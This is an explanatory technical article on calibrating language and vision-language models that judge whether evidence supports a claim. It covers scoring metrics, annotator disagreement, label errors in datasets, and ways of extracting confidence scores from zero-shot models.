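# Calibrating language and vision-language models as judges of whether evidence supports a claim

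## What a support judge does and what it means to calibrate one

A support judge is a model that takes a claim and some evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The evidence can be a document, an image, a sound recording or a video. A judge that handles images or video frames as well as text is a vision-language model (VLM). Researchers use support judges to measure how often AI systems write things that their sources don't support. People can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per model-written biography to check it against Wikipedia, and estimated that checking 6,500 such texts by hand would cost $26,000.

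Judges make mistakes, and those mistakes affect any score computed from their verdicts. Calibrating a judge means comparing its output with human labels and adjusting the output, or how people interpret it, until the two match in some stated respect. Researchers use the word for at least three kinds of match, and a judge can achieve one while failing badly at another.

### One claim and one document

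*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) includes an example whose document is a short encyclopedia paragraph. The paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943, describes him as the lead guitarist of the Beatles, and names "Wonderwall Music", from November 1968, as his first solo album. The claim is that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The judge takes both texts as input and outputs "supported" or "unsupported".

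Rashkin and colleagues propose a simple test for the right answer, which is whether an ordinary reader would affirm the claim with "According to this source" in front of it. Here the reader would, after subtracting one date from the other. The test considers only the source, so whether a claim is supported can differ from whether it is true. Harrison was born in Liverpool, but a claim that he was is unsupported because the paragraph doesn't mention his birthplace. If the paragraph misprinted his birth year as 1944, the claim that he was 24 when the album appeared would be supported but false. The source must also support the whole claim. "Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968 on Apple Records" is true but unsupported, because the paragraph doesn't name the record label.

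Prompts for current judges are meant to enforce this separation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines, and its prompt tells the judge to treat the quotation as the only evidence and not to use outside knowledge. Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, though. Rashkin and colleagues point out that even in the Harrison example, to work out whose album "his" refers to, a reader needs to know that "George" is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. The medical prompt also tells an undecided judge to pick the verdict that gives the claim less credit. This instruction moves borderline claims towards rejection, so a benchmark with a more lenient one would report higher scores for the same texts.

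Judges also differ in the verdicts they can give. Some decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small, inexpensive judges and a benchmark for comparing judges, combines the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its data. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for checking the output of data-analysis agents, asks for separate judgments of whether the evidence is about the claim and whether it is sufficient. It labels a claim "supported" only when the evidence is sufficient.

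The middle label "partially supported" can mean either that some of what a text asserts lacks evidence or that the text omits some of what the evidence contains. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) used the stricter reading, under which omissions count. When GPT-4.1 checked each claim in an answer against the reference, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers in one dataset as partial. When it instead looked for each fact from the reference in the answer, it recognised 87%. The model and the texts were the same, so much of the apparent poor judgment came from a mismatch between the procedure and the definition of the label.

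A judge's verdict usually comes from a numerical score. *MiniCheck* describes its judges as functions that take a document and a claim and return a score, with the claim counted as supported if the score is above a threshold of 0.5. Some judges also present the score as a probability, which is a stricter standard. A score only has to rank better-supported claims above worse-supported ones, while a probability has to match how often claims given that value are in fact supported.

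### From verdicts to a benchmark score

A benchmark rarely judges a long text in one go. Min and colleagues found that a single ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so one verdict per sentence loses a lot. *FActScore* therefore splits each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and judges every one against a chosen source. The score of a response is

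supported facts ÷ all facts in the response,

and the score of the system is the average over all the responses it gave. ChatGPT got 58.3% on biographies, with human annotators as the judges. It had also declined to answer 14.2% of the prompts. Those prompts drop out of the average; had they counted as zeros, the score would have been 50.0%.

*MiniCheck* illustrates the splitting step with a one-sentence summary of a news interview. The summary says that some airlines argue they cannot control things like the weather or labor disputes, and that experts disagree. It splits into four facts: airlines say they cannot control the weather, airlines say they cannot control labor disputes, experts disagree about the weather, and experts disagree about labor disputes. The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather, so the claim that experts disagree about it is unsupported. The sentence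 scores 0 when judged as a whole and 3 out of 4 when judged fact by fact.

The number of claims a passage is split into is partly subjective. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that "atomic fact" has no rigorous definition, and cites a comparison in which one splitting method found 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. It gives the example of an athlete who was a medallist at the European Championships in 1986, which could be one claim or three. If only the year is wrong, the passage scores 0 as one claim and two thirds as three, even if the judge makes no errors. Splitting barely improves the judge's accuracy, at least on short claims. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, it raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% while multiplying the cost by two to four.

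The same procedure applies to other media. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators split each answer about a video into an average of 25.6 facts and linked each fact to the moment of picture or sound that should support it. The judge then has to look at or listen to that moment, but the arithmetic afterwards is the same.

### Three meanings of calibration

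A judge has *probability calibration* if each score it gives matches the fraction of claims with that score that annotators label supported. For example, annotators should label 80% of the claims scored 0.8 as supported. This is the standard meaning of calibration in machine learning. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the large image classifiers of the time were far more confident than they were accurate.

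*Threshold calibration* adjusts the judge's verdicts by changing the threshold for accepting a claim. The user decides whether wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected claims matter more and sets the threshold accordingly. A hospital checking medical summaries would set it high to avoid accepting unsupported claims.

The remaining meaning of calibration applies only to the overall support rate, the share of a system's claims that are supported. A benchmark's reported rate is calibrated if it equals the rate human annotators would have found, apart from sampling noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration dataset" in this sense, for a human-labelled sample used to correct the rate.

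Suppose annotators have labelled 100 claims and found 60 of them supported. A judge that gives every claim a score of 0.6, without reading anything, has perfectly calibrated probabilities but no useful threshold, because any threshold accepts all the claims or none. A judge that gives 0.30 to every supported claim and 0.20 to every unsupported one has badly calibrated probabilities. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it reports a support rate of zero, but at a threshold of 0.25 it makes no mistakes. A judge that accepts 60 claims at random reports the correct support rate, although on average 24 of the 60 will be unsupported.

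Real judges also show this conflict between a threshold that separates claims well and one that gives an accurate error rate. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tuned the threshold of Bespoke-7B, an open judge from the MiniCheck series, on human-labelled claims from one text-generating system. They then measured the gap between its estimated error rates and the true ones for five other systems. On one set of question-answering texts, the average gap was 14.4 percentage points with the default threshold. Tuning the threshold to remove the gap on the first system reduced the average gap on the others to 3.4 points. Tuning it for the best balanced accuracy, a standard measure of how well the verdicts separate supported from unsupported claims, raised the average gap to 20.2 points. The same pattern held on all four sets of texts.

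### The metrics, on one table of 100 claims

Each of the usual metrics measures a different part of this. Suppose a judge rates 100 claims using only four possible scores, and annotators have labelled the same claims (the numbers are invented).

| Judge's score | Claims | Labelled supported | Labelled unsupported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
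| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the judge accepts the top two rows. This gives 52 true positives (TP, supported and accepted), 18 false positives (FP, unsupported but accepted), 8 false negatives (FN, supported but rejected) and 22 true negatives (TN, unsupported and rejected).

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
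| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 52 ÷ 60 = 0.87 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 22 ÷ 40 = 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − c) ÷ (1 − c) | (0.74 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46 = 0.43 |
| Mean squared error (Brier score) | average of (p − y)² | 0.193 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Σ (n ÷ N) × abs(p̄ − f) | 0.09 |

In the formula for kappa, *a* is the share of claims on which the judge and annotators agree, here 74 of 100, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The judge accepts 70% of claims and the annotators accept 60%. If their decisions were independent, both would accept 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of claims and both would reject 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so *c* is 0.54.

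The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's score *p* and its label *y*, which is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Lower is better. In the top row, 40 claims contribute (0.9 − 1)² each and 10 contribute (0.9 − 0)² each. ECE groups claims with similar scores into bins. Each bin has *n* of the *N* claims, an average score *p̄* and a supported share *f*. ECE is the average gap between *p̄* and *f*, with each bin weighted by *n*/*N*. Each row of this table is a bin, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.09.

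The judge reports a support rate of 70% where the annotators found 60%, because it wrongly accepts 18 claims and wrongly rejects only 8. Raising the threshold to 0.8, so that only the top row passes, lowers TPR to 0.67 and raises TNR to 0.75. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.71, but the reported support rate drops to 50%. The two thresholds have the same balanced accuracy, yet they miss the true rate by ten points in opposite directions. Godbole and Jia found a similar pattern on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a TPR of 68% and a TNR of 53%, while Bespoke-7B reached the same balanced accuracy with TPR and TNR nearly swapped.

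Balanced accuracy has the advantage that it does not depend on what share of the claims are supported. If the judge's TPR and TNR stay as they were at the 0.5 threshold but 90% of the claims are supported, plain accuracy rises from 0.74 to about 0.84 and kappa falls from 0.43 to 0.31, though the judge is no better or worse at recognising either kind of claim. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) bases its case mainly on this advantage. In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the systems under test in 75.2% of contests. The figure was 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common score that ignores true negatives. This is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy as a single number, but it does not justify publishing only one number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*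 (2026) recommends reporting TPR and TNR separately, with confidence intervals.

All these metrics also depend on whose labels they use. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports kappa for eight judges of factual support against labels from a council of six language models. A high kappa in that setup means a judge agrees with other models, and errors they share would not lower it.

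### Why a low ECE can hide a poor judge

The judge that gives every claim 0.6 has an ECE of zero, because all 100 claims fall into one bin where the average score and the supported share are both 0.6. The judge in the table looks worse, with an ECE of 0.09, even though it separates the claims to some extent. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use this kind of case to argue that calibration metrics should play no part in deciding which classifier is better. They recommend proper scoring rules, measures on which a forecaster's best strategy is to report their true probability estimate. The Brier score is one of these, and it correctly ranks the judge in the table (0.193) ahead of the constant one (0.240).

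It can do so because it contains two quantities. When all the claims in a bin have the same score, as they do here,

Brier score = Σ (n ÷ N) × (p̄ − f)² + Σ (n ÷ N) × f × (1 − f).

The left-hand sum measures calibration error as ECE does, but with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The right-hand sum is large when the bins mix supported and unsupported claims, which means the judge has failed to separate them. The two sums are 0.009 and 0.184 for the judge in the table, and 0 and 0.240 for the constant judge. Nearly all of the first judge's error comes from poor separation, which ECE does not measure.

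This also limits what recalibration can achieve. Replacing the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 with the observed shares 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 reduces ECE to zero. But the same two rows are still above 0.5, so no verdict changes and the reported support rate is still 70%. Averaging the recalibrated probabilities instead of the verdicts gives the correct rate, 60%. Collot and colleagues describe averaging scores as the less common practice, so on most benchmarks better probabilities would not change the published number unless they also changed verdicts.

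ECE comes in two versions as well. The formula above uses the probability that the claim is supported. The version in Guo and colleagues uses the judge's confidence in its verdict, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "unsupported". *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that the two differ even when there are only two classes, and the difference can matter a good deal for a support rate. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to 50 claims, of which 40 are supported, and 0.1 to another 50, of which none are. It is 90% confident in every verdict and 90 of its 100 verdicts are correct, so the confidence version of ECE is zero. The version above gives 0.10. The judge's average score is 0.50 but the true support rate is 0.40, an error that the confidence version does not detect.

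### Graded support

So far every label has been a yes or a no. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people for a probability instead. They started from natural language inference, an older task in which annotators decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowdworkers rated 61,597 sentence pairs from an existing dataset, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The slider had extra resolution near 0 and 1, where people are most sensitive to small differences. Each pair's label was the average of two or three people's ratings.

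The answers varied widely within a single category. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, people put the chance that he is performing on stage at 84%, that he is performing in a bar at 14%, and that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. All three pairs are labelled "neutral" in the original data. The average answer was 93% for pairs labelled as entailed, 43% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions.

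With labels like these, mean squared error works as before, except that *y* can now be any number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also report the correlation between predicted and human probabilities. Their best model, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, reached a correlation of 0.68 and a squared error of 0.069 on the development data. Fresh ratings from the same pool of annotators, three per pair, had a slightly higher correlation (0.70) but also a slightly higher squared error (0.076). A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, without the evidence, still reached a correlation of 0.38, which suggests that some of the apparent skill comes from learning which claims tend to be likely.

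Graded labels suit the study of probability calibration, but they measure something slightly different from what a factuality benchmark tests. The crowdworkers estimated how likely a statement was to be true, and they could use what they knew about singers and microphones. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trains newer models partly on this data, defines its target the same way, as the probability of a proposition given a context. If the evidence alone must be sufficient, the claim about the man on the stage is unsupported, however likely it is. A judge that exactly matched the human figure of 84% would accept the claim at any ordinary threshold, which would count as an error on the benchmark.

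## What human annotators agree on when they judge support

Every metric so far treats the human label as correct, but annotators often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim, and some labels in published datasets are wrong. A judge's measured error therefore depends partly on whose label the researchers kept.

### Why two annotators label the same claim differently

Annotators sometimes disagree because the instructions don't fully specify what counts as support. Suppose a document gives a quantity as 1000.3 and the claim gives it as 1000. The claim is supported if the guidelines allow rounding and unsupported if they require an exact match. If they don't cover rounding, each annotator has to guess, as Seo, Han and colleagues point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025).

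Annotators also differ in what they know and in how much of that knowledge they think they may use. Another of Seo and colleagues' documents describes the Araona language with a table of phonetic symbols, and the claim is that Araona's consonants include the Spanish ñ. Readers will accept the claim if they know that the symbol ɲ stands for that sound, but otherwise they will find no ñ in the document.

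Other claims need an inference, and people disagree about how strong it has to be. In *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked claims about customer-service conversations. In one conversation, a customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, and the claim described the customer as frustrated. Some annotators thought the concern could have led to frustration, while others thought this went beyond the transcript. The annotators agreed with each other when a customer said "That's great news!" and the claim was that the customer was satisfied.

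Finally, people make mistakes. An annotator who misread George Harrison's birth year as 1944 would reject the supported claim that he was 25 when his first solo album came out. In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether a label is a mistake. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who chose "contradiction" for a claim that placed a photo's scene in Colorado, because there was no evidence of Colorado. The guidelines put missing evidence under "neutral", but the researchers hesitate to call this an error, since people may draw the line between the two labels differently. This problem doesn't arise when the only options are "supported" and "unsupported", because both labels then become "unsupported".

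Better instructions remove some of the disagreement. When Shin and colleagues gave two annotators no guidance, the annotators' kappa was 0.28. The researchers then wrote a guideline that splits each claim into parts. Annotators look for explicit mentions of concrete things such as a plan or a dentist, accept implied evidence for feelings and choices, and check separately whether the parts relate to each other as claimed. Kappa rose to 0.58 with the guideline, and reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed the claims they considered inherently ambiguous. The published benchmark has 410 claims and leaves out 84 others, 31 about feelings and 53 about relations such as cause. It therefore doesn't test how a judge handles the claims that divided people, which would also come up in real use.

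### Agreement on the wrong criterion

Two annotators can agree closely and still use a different criterion from the judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which every question has a short reference answer, such as "Paris". Benchmarks built on these datasets label a model's answer as a hallucination or not, but that label can have two meanings. For a reference *R* and a claim *c* in the answer, *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim.

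- An answer fails *reference faithfulness* if it contains any claim for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
- An answer fails *factual correctness* if it contains any claim for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c* holds, or any specific, checkable detail that is false.

Reference faithfulness is support with the short reference as the evidence. The two criteria usually agree. If the reference is "Paris", the answers "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" fail both. The criteria differ when an answer adds a true detail. For example, the reference for the colour of a clear sky may be "Blue" while the model answers that it is blue, specifically cerulean.

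The researchers took 300 questions from three datasets: one of trivia, one of questions that require combining facts, and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three small open models each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness and could consult outside sources when the reference was too short to settle a detail. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90.3% of these 300, with a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Kappa was lower on the misconception questions, at 0.690.

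Seven language models then judged the same answers. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference did not support and ruled out outside knowledge. Another prompt asked for judgments of factual correctness and specified that a claim missing from the reference does not necessarily contradict it. On answers from Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had found correct, and its kappa was 0.02. With the factual correctness prompt, it flagged 40 of them, and its kappa rose to 0.62. The kappa of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on these answers barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. The small model Llama-3-8B got worse on two of the three sets of answers, mostly because it missed more of the false ones.

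The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the improvement could have come from its structure. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version for each criterion and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. The table shows the model's kappa with the main annotator on all 900 answers.

| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
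|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure barely helped under factual correctness and hurt under faithfulness, where the number of correct answers flagged rose from 266 to 317 out of 499. The structure probably made the judge apply the faithfulness rule more strictly, so it disagreed more with an annotator who was using a different rule. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, cutting the elaborations out of a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers that the faithfulness prompt flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

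The researchers collected human labels for truth but not for faithfulness, so these results don't show that the judges were bad at judging support. On a benchmark of support, GPT-5.4 might have been right to reject true additions, and Claude's high agreement with the human labels under the faithfulness prompt might mean that it did not follow the instruction literally.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in existing datasets

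Even when the criterion is clear, dataset labels can be wrong. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets and had four language models judge each one. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims. Another model checked the reasoning behind these disagreements for completeness, coherence and soundness, which left 344 cases. Two of the researchers examined each case.

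The researchers reviewed cases where a model disputed a label with reasoning that passed the checks. They concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in the other 68, so the label was wrong more often than the model. The researchers agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the cases in the first round, and they rechecked many of them to rule out their own mistakes.

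In 38% of the ambiguous claims, the largest group, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as only part of a name that the claim gave in full. Another 30% were ambiguous because of wording. In one example, a spokesperson for the betting company Paddy Power said after an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim was that the company had apologised. Background knowledge caused the ambiguity in 20% and numerical precision in 10%.

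Wrong and ambiguous claims make up about 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets. They had already used a language model to screen out claims too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which removed about 42% of the candidates. Their search also can't find a wrong label that all four models accepted. The researchers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but told them not to trust it fully. Both could have nudged them towards the models' verdicts.

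Cleaning the data changed the ranking of judges by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck judge fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous claims alone, o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 and MiniCheck 30.9, both worse than random guessing. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases. The selection must also have contributed to these low scores, because a claim could enter this group only if at least one screening model had disagreed with its label. Removing such claims helps any judge that tends to agree with the screening models. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other general-purpose models probably share some of their tendencies, so the new ranking is less certain than the finding that many labels were wrong.

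### The same claim with a caption and with a photo

Riedler and colleagues tested whether a photo settles questions that a short caption leaves open. They used 225 claims originally labeled "neutral" in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose premises are photo captions. Five people judged each claim against the caption, and the same five later judged it against the photo. Each time, they chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, explained their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The 2,250 judgments came from a pool of 21 annotators.

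On average, annotators disagreed with each other about as much on photos as on captions. The entropy of their labels, which is 0 when all five choose the same label and about 1.52 when they split 2–2–1, averaged 0.47 for captions and 0.54 for photos. The confidence interval for the difference (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. All five annotators agreed on 105 captions and 92 photos.

Votes on individual claims changed much more than this average shows. Disagreement fell on 63 claims and rose on 85. On another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but votes moved between labels. With the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five annotators were neutral on whether a hunter was posing with his dog. With the photo, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. For the claim that a dog playing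 with a football is happy, votes split 3–2 between neutral and entailment with the caption, and each annotator kept the same label with the photo.

Some of these label changes were due to the study's design. The researchers chose claims so that earlier labels for the photos were evenly divided among the three options, which made changes from "neutral" likely. Nobody judged the same caption twice, so the study can't show how much people's answers would vary with no change in the evidence.

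Annotators were often confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was about 5.4 on unanimous claims and about 4.7 on claims where they split 3–2. A single annotator asked to flag uncertain cases would therefore miss many disputed claims.

Riedler and colleagues also tested how well 13 open vision-language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reproduced the spread of votes. They used total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 60–40 between two labels and the model gives those labels 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.3. The models' average distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 with captions and from 0.39 to 0.56 with photos. All 13 did worse with photos, even on the 81 claims for which most people chose "neutral" after seeing the photo. The best accuracy against the majority label also dropped,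 from 91% with captions to 62% with photos. The models were not reliably uncertain where people disagreed or lacked confidence. The median correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of what people in general would answer. If 60% of all annotators would choose one label and 40% another, a model that gave exactly those probabilities would still be an average of 0.17 away from a sample of five votes. Some of the measured distance is sampling noise. But annotators disagreed with each other about as much with captions as with photos, so the noise should be similar for both and can't explain why the models did so much worse with photos.

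### Calibration when people disagree

Disagreement also undermines the usual test of probability calibration. Suppose that for each of 100 claims, 70% of annotators would say "supported". A dataset that keeps only the majority label marks all 100 as supported. A judge that gives every claim 0.7 matches human opinion exactly but has an ECE of 0.30, while a judge that gives every claim 1.0 has an ECE of zero. The support rate also depends on how votes are counted, and is 100% by majority label but 70% if every vote counts equally.

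*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about the confidence version of ECE and demonstrates it on ChaosNLI. This dataset has 100 votes for each pair of sentences and includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Baan and colleagues tested an "oracle" that outputs the actual vote shares. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model that picked the majority label 74% of the time, had a better ECE of 0.14.

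They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares one item at a time, using total variation distance. With only two labels, this is the gap between the judge's score and the share of annotators who accept the claim. The oracle's distance is zero, as it should be. Temperature scaling, a standard method that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by a common factor, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. But its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items had a near-perfect match. Random samples of 20 votes, used to predict the full 100, made far fewer large errors than RoBERTa did with or without temperature scaling.

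Another fix, which needs only one vote per claim, is to compare the judge with a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority. In the example of 100 claims, about 70 would then have the label "supported", and a score of 0.7 would be calibrated. But a judge that gave every claim the overall support rate as its score would also be calibrated. Testing whether a judge's scores reflect which claims are disputed requires several votes per claim, which most datasets lack.

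A judge should match the spread of annotators' votes only where the spread reflects real disagreement, not misreadings. A rule about rounding would settle the case of 1000.3 and 1000 better than a probability would. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise is difficult. The definition of support resolves some disputes. For example, a photo of a dog playing isn't sufficient evidence that the dog is happy, even if two of five people think it is. It makes sense to define the criterion clearly and correct mistakes before training a judge to match the disagreement that remains. Datasets record this disagreement in different ways. FaithBench, a benchmark of model-written summaries, has separate "benign" and "questionable" labels, while some annotators of video claims give probabilities.

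### How much agreement to ask of a judge

The agreement between two people, which researchers often treat as the most a judge could achieve, is too low a limit if the disagreements are all mistakes. Suppose Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators, who agreed on 90.3% of answers, made independent mistakes equally often. Each would then be right about 95% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.905. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on about 95% of answers, which corresponds to a kappa near 0.90, compared with 0.81 between the two annotators. But if the disagreements come from different reasonable readings, no judge can match both annotators, and the best it can do is predict the more common reading.

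The comparison also depends on which items are in the sample. About 29% of Valjakka and colleagues' answers were cut off at the model's length limit. On the complete answers, the three best judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the main annotator, close to the second annotator's 0.83. On the cut-off answers, the judges' kappas were 0.53 to 0.58, while the second annotator's was 0.75. The 0.75 is based on only 87 answers, so the exact gap is uncertain. But agreement fell steadily with length even among complete answers, so a judge that matches people on short answers may not do so on long ones.

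A judge's agreement with human annotators means little when the annotators barely agree with each other. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people and five models judge whether later astronomy papers had answered a set of research questions. The two people had a kappa of 0.17 with each other, and the models had 0.17 to 0.26 with the one who was a professional annotator. Mao concludes that the labelling scheme had failed, even though the models agreed with the professional at least as well as the other person did. The strongest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so checking them only against other models would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. The task was harder and vaguer than checking a claim against a document, but the same risk exists wherever a panel of models supplies the reference labels. Mao recommends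 measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against their labels.

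## How a zero-shot language model scores support, and why the score misleads

Calibrating a judge against human labels requires a score, but a general-purpose language model only generates text, so its users have to turn that text into a number. In the zero-shot case, the prompt contains instructions, the evidence and the claim, but no labelled examples. Users can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, ask it to write a probability, or ask the same question several times and count the answers. These methods can give different scores for the same claim.

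### The probability of "yes" against "no"

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the score can be the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

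score = e^(logit of "yes") ÷ (e^(logit of "yes") + e^(logit of "no")).

If the logits are 6.2 for "yes" and 4.8 for "no", the score is e^6.2 ÷ (e^6.2 + e^4.8), or about 493 ÷ (493 + 122) = 0.80. The score depends only on the gap between the logits, which here is 1.4.

The formula ignores every other token, so the score can be high even when the model is unlikely to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "yes", 1.6 for "no" and 6.0 for "The", because the model was about to begin a full sentence. The gap is still 1.4 and the score still 0.80, but "yes" and "no" together have only 6% of the probability. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a model's confidence, uses the plain probability of the "True" option without dividing by the alternatives. Applied to "yes" here, that rule would give a score of 0.05.

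This method also needs access to token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists which commercial models provide them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. Even when the probability is available, it is less informative if the judge reasons in writing before it answers. The final "yes" then mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written, so its probability can be near 1 even when the decision was borderline.

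### A probability written out in words

Asking the judge for a number works with any model. The judge usually gives a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, so "unsupported, 90" becomes a support score of 0.10.

The scores are much coarser than a 0–100 scale suggests. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a confidence of 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, and 79% of those were correct. If a judge scores claims this way, its user has little choice of threshold, because all the claims with the most common score pass or fail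 together.

Ratings also depend on how the prompt asks for them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats. Ratings that reflected a single stable quantity should have correlated at 0.60 or more across formats, but all three correlations were well below that, and one was slightly negative. With the ordinary 0–100 format, 13,121 of 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. This may partly explain the low correlations, since limited variation tends to weaken them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, also state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Both studies measured models' confidence in their own answers, so the exact figures may not apply to judging someone else's claim.

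A hybrid method recovers some of the lost detail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." and using them to weight an average of the midpoints of the corresponding ranges. If the digit 9 has probability 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 2 has 0.1, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.85. The written answer would probably be 0.9, which doesn't show the 10% chance of a very low score. But this method again requires token probabilities.

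### The share of "yes" over repeated answers

One way to score support is to ask the model the same question several times and take the share of "yes" answers. This requires neither token probabilities nor a written number, but it takes several calls per claim and only works if the answers vary.

How much the judge's answers vary depends on the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1, a judge whose logit for "yes" is 1.4 higher than its logit for "no" answers "yes" 80% of the time. At temperature 0.1 the gap becomes 14, and fewer than one in a million answers would be "no". The score is then 1 and no longer reflects the judge's uncertainty.

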